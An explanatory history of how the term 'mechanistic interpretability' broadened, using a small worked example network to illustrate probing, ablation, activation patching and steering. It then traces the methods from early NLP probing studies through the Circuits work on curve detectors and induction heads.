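# How the meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" broadened, 2020 to 2026

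## What can be read, changed and explained inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts turn inputs into outputs. Developers choose how a neural network learns from data, but they do not write the resulting computation. When the term appeared around 2020, it meant reverse engineering a trained network to recover a human-readable account of the algorithm it carries out. By 2026, researchers commonly applied the term to almost any work on the inside of a model, including work that only detects information there or only changes how the model behaves.

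*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability", two of them technical. In the narrow technical sense, it is the discovery of causal mechanisms inside a network. In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or activations. The history below runs from the narrow sense to the broad one, and this section introduces the vocabulary and the very small network needed to follow it.

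### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps grouped into layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers a layer computes for a particular input. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model used in an experiment below, has about 70 billion weights in 80 layers.

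Most of the models in this history are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of activations for each token position. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update as a sum:

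new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head compares one token position with others and moves a mixture of their information to that position, in proportions set by the comparison. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms the information already there. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the token's starting representation plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added. A researcher can therefore remove or replace one head's contribution.

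A list of activations is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a direction is a vector in that space. To measure how strongly an activation points along a direction, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. For the activations (3, 1), the direction (1, 0) gives 3, which is the first entry. The direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, which mixes both entries. A single entry, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers look for concepts along directions. They assume that a larger measurement means more of the concept and that adding the direction pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues regard this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

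### Four ways of working on activations

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations at a given layer. Probing does not change the network.

Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average, to see whether the output depends on it.

Activation patching tests what an activation causes by copying it from a run on one input into a run on another. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activation of one component, and then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place. If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

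Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. A common way to compute the vector is to take the average activation on examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average on examples of the unwanted behaviour.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, four hidden values and one output. The first layer computes

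h = (x1, x1, x2, 0)

and the second computes

y = 2·h1 + 0·h2 + h3 + 5·h4

When x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the hidden values are (3, 3, 1, 0) and the output is 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 7. Suppose a researcher cannot see the weights and has only the four methods above.

A probe on h2 recovers x1 without error because h2 is a copy of x1. By the usual standard of probing, this is a perfect result. But the second layer multiplies h2 by zero, so h2 doesn't affect the output. Setting h2 to zero gives (3, 0, 1, 0), and the output is still 7, as it would be if h2 were set to 1,000.

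The results for h4 are the opposite. Adding 1 to it gives (3, 3, 1, 1) and an output of 12. This change raises the output by 5 on any input, more than adding 1 to any other hidden value does, so h4 is excellent for controlling the output. But it is zero on every real input, so it plays no part in how the network computes 7, and a probe trained on it would have nothing to learn from.

Setting h1 to zero gives (0, 3, 1, 0), and the output falls from 7 to 1, so the network depends on h1 here. But the choice of replacement matters. If x1 averaged 3 over the data, replacing h1 with its average would leave this output at 7, and the researcher could miss the dependence.

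Patching needs a second input, here x1 = 5 and x2 = 4, which gives hidden values of (5, 5, 4, 0) and an output of 14. The table shows the result of each operation on the original run, which outputs 7 when nothing is changed.

| Hidden value | A probe recovers | Output after setting it to zero | Output after adding 1 | Output after patching from the second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
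| h2 | x1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| h3 | x2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| h4 | nothing | 7 | 12 | 7 |

Patching h1 raises the output by 4 and patching h3 raises it by 3, which together make up the whole gap between 7 and 14. Patching h4 does nothing, although adding 1 to h4 changed the output more than adding 1 to any other hidden value. This is because a patch can only insert values that the network produces on real inputs, and h4 is zero on all of them.

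Makelov and colleagues built a similar network with three hidden values, and their terms apply to this one too. They call a part of the activations causally disconnected if no value placed there changes the output, as with h2. They call it dormant if the values it takes on real data make no difference to the output but some other value would, as with h4.

The mechanism is the statement y = 2·x1 + x2, carried by h1 and h3.

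### Decodable, used, steerable, explained

The toy network shows how four easily confused claims differ. Information is decodable at some place in a network if a probe can recover it from the activations there. The model uses that information if its output on real inputs depends on those activations. Behaviour is steerable at that place if adding something to the activations changes the output in the intended way. Behaviour is explained if someone can describe how the network's parts compute it, and the description remains accurate on new inputs and interventions.

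A probe can decode x1 from h2, but the network does not use it there. Changing h4 can steer the output, although the network uses nothing there and a probe finds nothing. h1 passes all three tests, but its results still do not amount to an explanation. When x1 was 3, setting h1 to zero lowered the output by 6. That result fits both doubling x1 and computing x1² − x1, since both give 6 when x1 is 3 and 0 when x1 is 0. Patching in 5 in place of 3 distinguishes the two, because doubling would give an output of 11 and the alternative would give 21. The observed output was 11, which supports doubling. The role of x2 remains unknown until someone also tests h3.

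In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) requires a mechanistic explanation to be localised, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. The statement about the toy network meets all four requirements. It identifies h1 and h3 and specifies how their contributions combine. It also predicts that the untried input x1 = 10, x2 = 2 will give an output of 22, and that removing h1 and h3 together will give an output of zero.

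Zhao adds that an explanation always concerns a particular behaviour on a particular range of inputs. Even in this small network, the statement y = 2·x1 + x2 is correct to leave out the weight of 5 on h4 only as long as h4 stays at zero. If someone joined the network to a larger one that sent a signal into h4, the statement would become false, even though the weights it describes had not changed. Copying out all the weights would avoid this problem and is reasonable for twelve weights, but a list of 70 billion would not help the reader understand the network.

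Ablation can also mislead, as a small change to the toy network shows. Suppose the output depends on the larger of the two copies, so that y = 2·max(h1, h2) + h3, and x1 is positive. Removing either h1 or h2 alone leaves the output at 7, because the other supplies the same number. Removing both lowers it to 1. A researcher who tested one value at a time would conclude that the network does not use x1, even though most of the output comes from it. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that an unchanged output after removal does not show that the information is unused, since a second copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour.

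Results like the probe on h2 count as mechanistic interpretability in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. Finding x1 in h2 describes the network's internals, which is enough for the broad sense. But it doesn't identify a causal mechanism, so in the narrow sense it is at most a lead to follow up.

### The same gaps in trained models

Someone put h2 and h4 in their network deliberately, but trained networks also contain close relatives of h2. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as its tokens, to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, probes on the patches containing objects recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes on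 the same patches did much worse, but moving one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though that object was present in both images. A probe can therefore miss activations that affect the answer and pick out ones that don't. The experiment covers only one small model and artificial images, but that is enough for a counterexample.

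Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found a comparable gap in Llama-3.3-70B. They had the model write 28 research-planning dialogues between characters at four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, without letting the characters state their credentials. Probes identified the conversation partner's level most accurately at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79 compared with 0.25 for guessing. They then took the difference in activations between two dialogues that differed in one participant's expertise and added it at various layers. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36, on a scale where 1 means the difference carries through fully to the last layer.

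The measure of "carrying through" is a probe on the last layer, and the accuracy of probes for expertise fell close to chance before the middle of the network, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Two checks that don't use a probe support the pattern. Additions in the late layers changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while additions at layer 8 changed almost none. The similarity between altered and unaltered final activations also started to fall sharply only at layer 8.

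A real counterpart to h4 is harder to establish in a large model, because nobody can run one on every possible input to confirm that a direction stays inactive. The evidence so far is less direct. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines vectors intended to make a Llama and a Qwen model perform simple word tasks. The vectors that worked were much larger than the activation changes that occur naturally in those models. In Llama, the vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four other directions of the same length reached at most 0.085, so the direction clearly mattered. In Qwen, the intended vector scored 0.544, but three of the comparison directions scored higher, between 0.612 and 0.665.

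A further test kept the task the same but reassigned the output labels. The models followed the new labels without steering, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match. If the added vector had recreated the model's ordinary representation of the task, the steered answers should have followed the new labels too. The success of the steering does not show what the large vectors do inside the model, which remains an open question.

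## Before the label: probing and causal tests in language research, 2016 to 2021

Before anyone used the term "mechanistic interpretability", language researchers had found that a neural network does not necessarily use the information that can be decoded from it. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace focused studies of linguistic structure inside neural networks back to 2016, in natural language processing (NLP). Over the next five years, NLP researchers trained many probes, found that a high score could mean very little, and turned to experiments that change activations. Much of this work fits the broad technical sense of mechanistic interpretability, and some of it fits the narrow one. The models were small by today's standards and their scores are outdated, but researchers still use the checks developed in this period.

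The first BlackboxNLP workshop, which became the field's main meeting, took place in October 2018 at EMNLP, a large NLP conference. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019), a report on the workshop, records 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. In 2020 the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added a track for interpretability and analysis.

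Researchers had no agreed way to judge the results. Alishahi and colleagues noted that the findings in several submissions were checked only against existing intuitions. They warned that an explanation can seem reasonable to a person without being the basis of the model's decision.

### Training a probe

Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists a 2016 study by Shi, Padhi and Knight among the early examples of probing. They used the method to find out how much grammar a translation system had learned without having any built in.

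In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, on tasks such as translation and next-word prediction. They then froze the weights and ran the networks on the Penn Treebank, a collection of about 50,000 newspaper sentences in which every word carries one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In "Soon she was running the office", "she" is tagged as a pronoun and "office" as a noun. They trained a probe to predict each word's tag from the network's activations at that word, then measured its accuracy on sentences it had not seen.

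Their probe was a small MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Many other studies used a linear probe, which takes the activations h and computes

tag scores = A·h + b

and picks the tag with the highest score. A and b are the numbers that training adjusts. Each row of A is a direction, so a linear probe can only find information that lies along directions in the activations.

The networks trained to predict words from both the left and the right did best, beating networks trained on other tasks even when those networks had seen far more text. On its own, this result suggests that word prediction teaches a network grammar.

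### High scores from untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman also probed an untrained LSTM with random initial weights. It came within 3 percentage points of the best trained network on part-of-speech tags, and within 8 points on a harder task with 1,327 tags that describe how each word can combine with its neighbours.

An untrained network cannot have learned grammar, but its activations still depend on the words it has read. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recognising those words and memorising their tags. When they gave the probes only 1% of the labelled data, the untrained network did worse than every trained one, and worse even than giving each word its most common tag. They also trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activations, and here the untrained network did better than all the trained ones. Training had taught the networks something about grammar,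 but this mostly didn't show in the accuracy of probes trained on plenty of data.

In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) found something similar for whole sentences. They used networks with random weights to combine existing word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent individual words, and trained only a linear classifier on top. Across ten tasks, such as judging sentiment and spotting paraphrases, the best random network for each task scored on average 1.7 points below InferSent, a trained sentence model. It scored 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, though SkipThought used older word embeddings.

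Saphra and Wiegreffe cite two papers, Zhang and Bowman's and Wieting and Kiela's, for the claim that probes often seemed to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones. Zhang and Bowman's neighbouring-word test supports this, but on their tagging tasks the best trained networks outperformed the random ones. Wieting and Kiela used trained word embeddings, so their result shows that training the sentence model as well added little.

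### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a score comes from memorisation. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Run" might always be a preposition and "the" always a plural noun. Nothing in the language predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

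selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe predicts real tags well and random ones badly. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 LSTM language model, and on an untrained version of its upper layers. Figures are percentages or differences between percentages.

| Probe | Activations from | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
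| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large MLP and the linear probe are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP can also predict 92.8% of meaningless labels correctly, so its accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. ELMo's second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points in accuracy, but by 10.8 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on the second layer depend less on recognising individual words, and so must use something ELMo learned in training.

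Selectivity alone cannot always determine which probe to use. In finding which word in a sentence another word depends on grammatically, the MLP was more accurate than the simpler probe (92.3% against 89.0%) but had a selectivity of −0.7. ELMo may store some information about sentence structure in a form that a simple probe cannot read, and choosing the most selective probe would then miss that information.

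Pimentel and colleagues objected to the design of control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best way to solve a control task is therefore simply to memorise each word's tag, so the task imitates a language task poorly. Belinkov reports that they also argued for using the most powerful probe available, because a weaker one may underestimate how much information the activations contain. They proposed a different baseline, but later work found it almost equivalent to control tasks.

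Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measured how many bits it would take to send the correct labels to someone who already had the activations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that has to memorise thousands of words scores worse even if its accuracy is high.

Control tasks have stayed in use longer than the models they were built for. Barez and colleagues teach them, along with selectivity, in their 2026 survey. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tags by giving each word a random tag, as Hewitt and Liang did.

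*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether patching in a particular activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To account for this, one of the controls shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

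### What a good score leaves open

Even a selective probe shows only that information is decodable. Belinkov attributes this limit to how probes are trained. The probe is trained after the original model is finished, and its score does not depend on how the model uses its activations. With suitable baselines, a researcher can say that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Belinkov says early work largely assumed that the model also used the property.

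In one experiment described in the survey, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Like x1 in h2 of the toy network, the property was decodable but of no use to the model.

Probing is also limited, even with better controls, to properties that researchers choose before they start, so a probe will not reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for.

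### Removing a property

Giulianelli and colleagues had already gone beyond probing in the paper that won the best paper award at the first BlackboxNLP workshop. They trained a probe to read from a language model's activations whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, then used the probe's errors to adjust the activations while the model ran. The model became better at matching verbs to their subjects, which is evidence that it used the information the probe had found.

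Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, addressed the same question by removing information. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the directions it used from the activations. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do much better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to the rest of the model and checked whether its predictions had changed.

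Removing anything from a model can damage it, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows their results, as percentages, for the last layer of BERT, a transformer released in 2018 that predicts words from the text on both sides. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
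|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about parts of speech clearly hurt the model's performance, but removing information about where phrases start and end did not, even though probes found it fairly easily. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to the damage from removal, although six is a small number for such a test.

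Most of the damage in the first row may have little to do with grammar. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues took out 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions was nearly as destructive. When they gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its final step, its accuracy recovered fully for the 12-class part-of-speech labels, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations.

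The result for phrases comes from an experiment in which BERT could see the word it had to predict, so the task was close to copying. When the researchers hid the word, BERT's accuracy was 57.7% before they removed anything. Removing information about where phrases start or end lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. Whether a model uses a piece of information can therefore depend on the task.

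A property was also not always most important in the layer where probes read it best. When a word was hidden, probes read its part of speech accurately only in BERT's last layers, but removing part-of-speech information did some of its greatest damage around layer 3. Okamoto and Sarti's 2026 results on Llama, described in the previous section, show the opposite mismatch, with information readable in early layers and influential in late ones.

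Elazar and colleagues advised caution about causal conclusions. Their method leaves behind any information about the property that a linear probe cannot find, and it removes other information that correlates with the property. It also does not show which part of a layer carries the information the network uses. In the toy network, if x1 and x2 were unrelated, the procedure would remove x1 from both h1 and h2, and the output would fall from 7 to 1. That would show that the network uses x1, but not that h1 carries it.

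### Swapping activations between runs

Two papers from April 2020 tested particular components by giving them values from a different input. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed their method from the study of cause and effect in fields such as medicine. If a drug causes headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them affects their recovery, then the drug has an indirect effect on recovery through the aspirin, as well as any direct effect. Vig and colleagues treated parts of a network as mediators between input and output, just as the aspirin is a mediator between the drug and recovery.

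They used the method to study gender bias in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. They defined the total effect of changing the word as

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the nurse sentence but gave the neuron the value it had in the man sentence. If that change doubled the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.28 / 0.14 − 1 = 1. To find the direct effect, they changed the sentence but held the neuron at its original value.

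Vig and colleagues did the same with attention heads, using sentences in which "she" or "he" could refer to either of two people. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Most of the 10 were in the middle layers, and an untrained model showed no such concentration. The other 134 heads may still matter. The study found that many heads reduce the effect, so 10 heads chosen for their large contributions can match a total in which others partly cancel out.

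This experiment shows where the bias passes through the network, but not what computation happens there. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, began with a proposed algorithm and tested whether the network followed it. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "They are holding flowers" implies "they are holding plants", but with "not" in both sentences the implication runs the other way. A simple algorithm solves every example in two steps:

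1. Work out which of the two differing words is more general.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the answer.

After ordinary training, BERT correctly answered 94.4% of the examples without "not", but only 2.2% of those with it. After further training on negated sentences, it correctly answered 90.0% of new negated sentences whose key words it had never seen negated in training. This accuracy does not show that BERT follows the two steps.

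Geiger and colleagues looked for the result of the first step in 36 places inside BERT. Probes found it with high accuracy and high selectivity in 34 of them, so probing could barely narrow the search. They then used what they called an interchange intervention, running BERT on one example while replacing the activations at a single place with those from another example. According to the algorithm, if that place holds the result of the first step, swapping in the same relation should leave the answer unchanged, and swapping in the opposite relation should reverse it.

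The researchers made about 7 million swaps at the most promising place in BERT, one for every pair of the 2,678 examples. They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap gave the predicted answer, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37. If swaps had random effects, even one group larger than 20 would be extremely unlikely. But the largest group contains less than 4% of the examples, and the researchers chose the groups after seeing the results. The evidence supports their modest conclusion that BERT partly follows the algorithm. BERT may also follow it on other examples, since it could store the same information in different places for different examples.

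Geiger and colleagues described their target using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level is what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level is the steps it follows, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry them out. In this experiment, the correct answers belong to the computational level, the two-step procedure belongs to the algorithmic level, and BERT's activations are the closest thing to the implementation level. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that before the new label appeared, NLP researchers occasionally used "mechanism" in a related sense, to mean how a network implements an algorithm internally. Geiger and colleagues acknowledged that their test still lacked a formal basis, which later work on causal abstraction set out to provide.

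Both experiments used activation patching, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit these two papers with first applying it to neural networks. A popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability by the researcher Neel Nanda instead attributed the technique to a paper that Meng and colleagues published that year. Missed precedents like this one later caused friction between research communities.

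## The coinage: circuits and reverse engineering, 2020 to 2022

Chris Olah, who ran an interpretability team at OpenAI, coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" for work on computer vision, while language researchers were patching activations in BERT and GPT-2. He wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which then made up most interpretability research on image models. Saphra and Wiegreffe place the name's first public use in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal *Distill* between March 2020 and April 2021.

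### Saliency maps and the tests some of them failed

A saliency map is a picture that shows which pixels affect a network's output. In the simplest version, a researcher gives the network a photograph, takes its score for "dog", and calculates how much the score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter. Pixels with a large effect appear bright on the map. If the dog's face is bright, the map seems to show that the network used the face.

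Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change. The simple maps described above did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that gives sharper pictures, stayed almost the same when the upper layers were random. Some maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained network. A person could see the outline of a dog in such a map and conclude that the network had recognised one. Zhang and Bowman had exposed a similar problem with probes that year, using an untrained LSTM.

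Even a map that passes these tests describes the network only near one input. Suppose a network's score is x1 times x2. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, a small increase in x1 raises the score by the same amount, and a small increase in x2 raises it by three times that increase. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, the two effects swap. The maps for these two inputs are both correct, but neither shows that the network multiplies its inputs.

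Olah later explained his reasons for the new name in posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain, where he worked before OpenAI, deeply distrusted saliency maps, and a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". He wanted the new name to show such sceptics that he was doing something different. His goal for his OpenAI team was to "understand how the weights of a neural network map to algorithms".

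The contrast made sense in computer vision, but less so in language research, where probes and causal interventions were already more common than saliency maps.

### Features, circuits and universality

The Circuits thread opened in March 2020 with an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), *Zoom In*. It makes three claims, which they call speculative:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, often to single neurons, and people can understand them.
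2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

Most of the evidence came from InceptionV1, a network trained to sort photographs into categories. In slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well.

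The team's most detailed example was a group of ten neurons that detect curves, each preferring a different orientation. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron at every position in an image. The connection between a neuron in one layer and one in the next is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The grid between an early curve detector and a later, more sophisticated one is five by five. When both prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative.

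A simplified example with invented numbers shows what such a grid computes. Suppose the later neuron detects arches. Five squares trace the arch and have a weight of 1, and the other twenty have a weight of −0.2. If the early detector outputs 1 at each of the five arch squares, the later neuron receives 5. If the early detector outputs 1 all along the top row, three of those squares lie on the arch and two do not, so the later neuron receives 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. The later neuron therefore responds most strongly when small pieces of curve line up into a larger one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arch, so an upside-down curve suppresses the neuron.

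In the real network, the whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation, so understanding one of the ten detectors helps a lot in understanding the other nine.

This explanation depends on the neurons really detecting curves, which the team tested in a separate article, *Curve Detectors*. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly one neuron had responded to each. The neuron responded most strongly to clear curves in its preferred orientation. But strong responses were rare, and many of the patches that caused weak responses had no curve that Cammarata could see. Weighted by response strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's activity. Further analysis found that some of the rest came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

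The most demanding test was to rebuild the circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the roughly 50,000 weights of an artificial network by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm. Its curve neurons responded much like the originals to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations. They worked less well on the colours and textures of real photographs, so the team had recovered the core of the algorithm, but not all of it.

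Olah and colleagues argued that circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In an example Olah gave in the 2020 slides, removing a neuron that detects right-facing animal heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

The claim about universality had much weaker support, which Olah and colleagues described as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four well-known vision networks, but had not checked whether the same circuits produced them. They also reported a serious obstacle to the first claim, which was that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. They called these neurons polysemantic. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them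 stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks spread features across many neurons to save space, an idea known as superposition.

### From binary to source code

Several members of the team moved to Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, and turned from vision models to language models. Their new series, the Transformer Circuits thread, began in December 2021 with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, this paper contains the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers". Elhage and colleagues compared this to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

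Programmers usually write software in a language people can read, with named variables and comments. A compiler then translates it into a binary, a string of machine instructions without the names or comments. Someone who has only the binary can run it and watch what it does, but must work out what each part is for. Training produces a neural network's weights directly, so there was never any source code to recover, and the reverse engineer has to write the first readable version.

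Olah developed the comparison in a June 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. In his analogy, weights are the binary, the network's architecture is the processor that runs it, and activations are the contents of memory. A neuron or direction that represents one thing is a variable. A weight means little to a reader who doesn't know what the activations on either side of it represent, just as the program line y = x + 5 means little without knowing what x and y represent.

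The analogy also explains why Olah thought full understanding might be possible. There are far too many possible images to check a network's behaviour on each one. A saliency map avoids this problem by describing the network only around one image. Reverse engineers avoid it by reading a program's code, which is a finite description of what the program does on all inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description of what the network does on all inputs.

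But this approach works only if someone can first divide the activations into meaningful variables. Olah suggested that finding these variables was arguably the central task. In some layers the arithmetic makes features more likely to line up with single neurons, which he called a privileged basis, but polysemantic neurons showed that features often do not.

Under this definition, the goal was to find the algorithm written in a model's weights, but researchers had to start by describing its activations. Those who completed only this first step could reasonably say their work was part of the project, so the definition itself contributed to the term's later broadening. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest for this reason that the drift towards the broad technical sense may have been inevitable.

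### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues began with transformers much simpler than any in practical use. Their models had at most two layers and no MLPs, only attention heads. A model with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A model with one layer can also use a single earlier token to adjust its prediction. The researchers could turn its weights into large tables of these adjustments, which they compared to a database. The tables left no algorithm hidden, but they held far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

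With two layers, heads can work together to carry out a new algorithm. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again later, the model must predict the next token.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of the first "urs" now also carries the information "the token before me was D".
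2. In the second layer, an induction head at the new "D" compares it with this information at every earlier position. It finds a match at "urs" and attends to that position.
3. The induction head copies "urs" to the current position, which raises the model's score for "urs" as the next token.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head predicts B the next time A appears, even if the pair never occurred in the training data. Elhage and colleagues confirmed that the heads still found the right positions in repeated sequences of random tokens.

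They also checked the weights. In each attention head, one matrix determines where the head attends and another determines what it copies. They tested both using eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix stretches or flips its inputs. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive. In the induction heads, the eigenvalues for matching and copying were both strongly positive. Elhage and colleagues warned that this is good evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it receives.

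In a larger study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues asked whether these heads explain why language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, an ability they called in-context learning. They tracked 34 transformers during training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

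Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. They also changed the definition of an induction head, because analysing the weights was too difficult in large models with MLPs. A head now counted if, on repeated random tokens, it attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence and raised that token's score. This made the term usable for models of any size, but a head could qualify without anyone having worked out how its weights produced the behaviour.

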